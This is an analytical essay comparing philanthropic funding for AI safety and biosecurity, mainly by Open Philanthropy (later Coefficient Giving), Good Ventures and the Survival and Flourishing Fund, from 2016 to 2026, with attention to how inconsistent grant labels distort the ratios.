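How Open Philanthropy used its research staff is better evidence of its interests than its grants are, because it could assign research without waiting for outside proposals. In 2019 it was building a team to examine the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes. Karnofsky reports that the team came to focus only on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. Three studies of this question were nearly complete by May 2020, and the team had no equivalent project on pandemics.

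Money from outside the movement also complicates the comparison. Todd noted that counting everyone who cost-effectively funded things like pandemic prevention and climate change would add billions of dollars to his total. Governments already spent so much on biosecurity that a longtermist donor who wanted global spending on AI and biosecurity to be equal would have had to give almost everything to AI.

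AI safety also had outside money, though much less of it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies the size of each team by a typical salary and doubles the result to cover other costs. The estimate shows that philanthropic grants became an increasingly incomplete measure of work on AI. However, it is from after 2020, and two of the companies didn't exist in 2019, so it doesn't establish how much AI companies were spending before the pandemic.

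In a later account of its strategy, Coefficient Giving says it sometimes joins many other funders in a large, well-funded field and sometimes enters a field with virtually no other money. Grants of the same size could therefore be a small share of one field's budget and most of another's.

### The funding gap after 2019

AI grants rose after the pandemic began, though still unevenly. Open Philanthropy's grants labelled as AI totalled at least $72 million in 2022, and three of them made up over half of that. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists about $46 million for AI safety in 2023 and estimates $63.6 million for 2024. All three figures are above the $41 million that biosecurity received in an average year before the pandemic, even though the biosecurity figure includes money from other donors.

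A July 2024 copy of the Wikipedia article *Open Philanthropy* puts the organisation's total funding since it began at over $370 million for AI and over $200 million for biosecurity, a ratio of about 1.9. If each field had received roughly $120 million by the end of 2019, as Todd's averages suggest, then AI received about $250 million over the next four and a half years and biosecurity about $80 million, a ratio of about 3.

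This subtraction is only approximate. Todd's figures include other donors, so Open Philanthropy's own early grants were smaller. Subtracting $100 million from each total instead gives a ratio of 2.7. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $336 million for AI, which is less than the Wikipedia figure despite covering a slightly longer period, so the two must define the category differently.

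Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, funds most of the work that Open Philanthropy recommends. From September 2023 to April 2024, the grants labeled AI in its published list total $31.7 million, 4.9 times the $6.5 million for those labeled biosecurity.

The period covers only eight months, and large grants again dominate the totals. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, received $10.5 million for "emerging technology initiatives", a third of the AI total. Without that grant, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding is 3.2. More than half of the biosecurity total is a single $3.55 million grant for research on influenza drugs, made in April 2024. Excluding only that grant, the ratio would be over 10.

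AI probably moved clearly ahead in funding between 2020 and 2022, and was well ahead by the winter of 2023–24. It's hard to be more precise because one large grant can change the order in any year.

Other donors also gave heavily to AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the FTX Future Fund, a charity linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made about $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, so some recipients may never have received the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. In 2025 it gave 86% of its money to AI, about 12 times the 7% it gave to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

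Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety that year through 226 public grants. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the total for all causes at over $1 billion, so AI safety received up to 40%.

The $400 million is over six times the 2024 estimate of $63.6 million, but AI funding probably didn't grow that fast. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025. If the 2025 total was about $1 billion, the increase was at least $330 million or so, and AI would account for practically all of that. More likely, the 2024 estimate was too low or used a narrower definition of AI safety. The $400 million also includes all grants from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and some of those grants may not be about AI.

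Unpublished grants create a similar problem. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) warned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of the organization's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. If Open Philanthropy publishes AI grants more slowly than biosecurity grants, or keeps them private more often, the public lists understate AI's lead.

Biosecurity funding averaged about $41 million a year from 2017 to 2019, so it would have had to grow about tenfold to match the $400 million for AI in 2025. It doesn't seem to have grown nearly that much. When a reader of *Historical EA funding data* asked whether AI had taken money from other existential risks, its author broke down Open Philanthropy's grants and found that, over roughly five years, funding for AI had risen while funding for the other risks had stayed about the same. Even if biosecurity funding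 had doubled by 2025, AI would still have received about five times as much.

| Period | Whose money | AI | Biosecurity | AI-to-bio ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | not stated | almost twice AI's amount | just over 0.5 |
| 2017–2019, per year | Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists | $40 million | $41 million | 0.98 |
| September 2023 to April 2024 | Good Ventures | $31.7 million | $6.5 million | 4.9 |
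| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $41–82 million (assumed) | about 5 to 10 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 86% | 7% | about 12 |

The rows come from different sets of donors, so the exact growth in the ratio means little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own donors, so its ratio of 12 isn't a later value for Open Philanthropy. But the first four rows all depend mainly on money from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the small differences between those rows can't explain the change from about 1 to around 5.

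The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, about as much as it gave to all causes together in 2025. Spending may fall short of that because grants often take longer to make than funders hope.

### How funders classify AI-enabled biological risk

Funders have no single rule for classifying projects that concern both AI and biology. In March 2024, Good Ventures gave $2.9 million to Future House, a research organisation, to test how well AI performs at biological research. Such tests can help show whether AI could assist someone in making a pathogen. Good Ventures put the grant under AI alone. If it had chosen biosecurity, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding for September 2023 to April 2024 would have been 3.0 instead of 4.9.

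A different set of grants has the opposite effect. Good Ventures put a number of AI projects under "Global Catastrophic Risks", including training programmes for alignment researchers, student AI safety groups and a shared London office. The clearly AI-related grants total about $6.8 million over the same eight months, while the only clear biosecurity grant under that heading was for $11,936. Counting these grants under AI and biosecurity instead raises the ratio from 4.9 to 5.9.

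Some grants have two labels, so adding up the categories would count some money twice. The influenza drug research counts as both scientific research and biosecurity, and in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* the AI grants from around the end of 2019 are also listed under global catastrophic risks. The same records include a grant of $38,350 to the Centre for Effective Altruism in January 2020 to support *The Precipice*. The book is about both AI and pandemics, but the grant has neither label. A smaller grant to publicize *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI, has the AI label.

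The labels have also differed between copies of the same database. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found 107 grants labelled as AI on the website, but only three in Open Philanthropy's downloadable file. Anyone relying on the file would have concluded that the organisation had barely funded AI.

Before 2020, the funding that was harder to classify mostly fell between biosecurity and ordinary science. In his review of 2019, Karnofsky listed Sherlock Biosciences, which develops diagnostic tests, under scientific research, although faster tests for a new virus would be useful in a pandemic.

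The overlap with AI matters more as new donors arrive. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to work on biosecurity within its "AI resilience" programme, which also covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that the foundation will give $250 million in 2026 and includes all of it in its table of AI safety funding.
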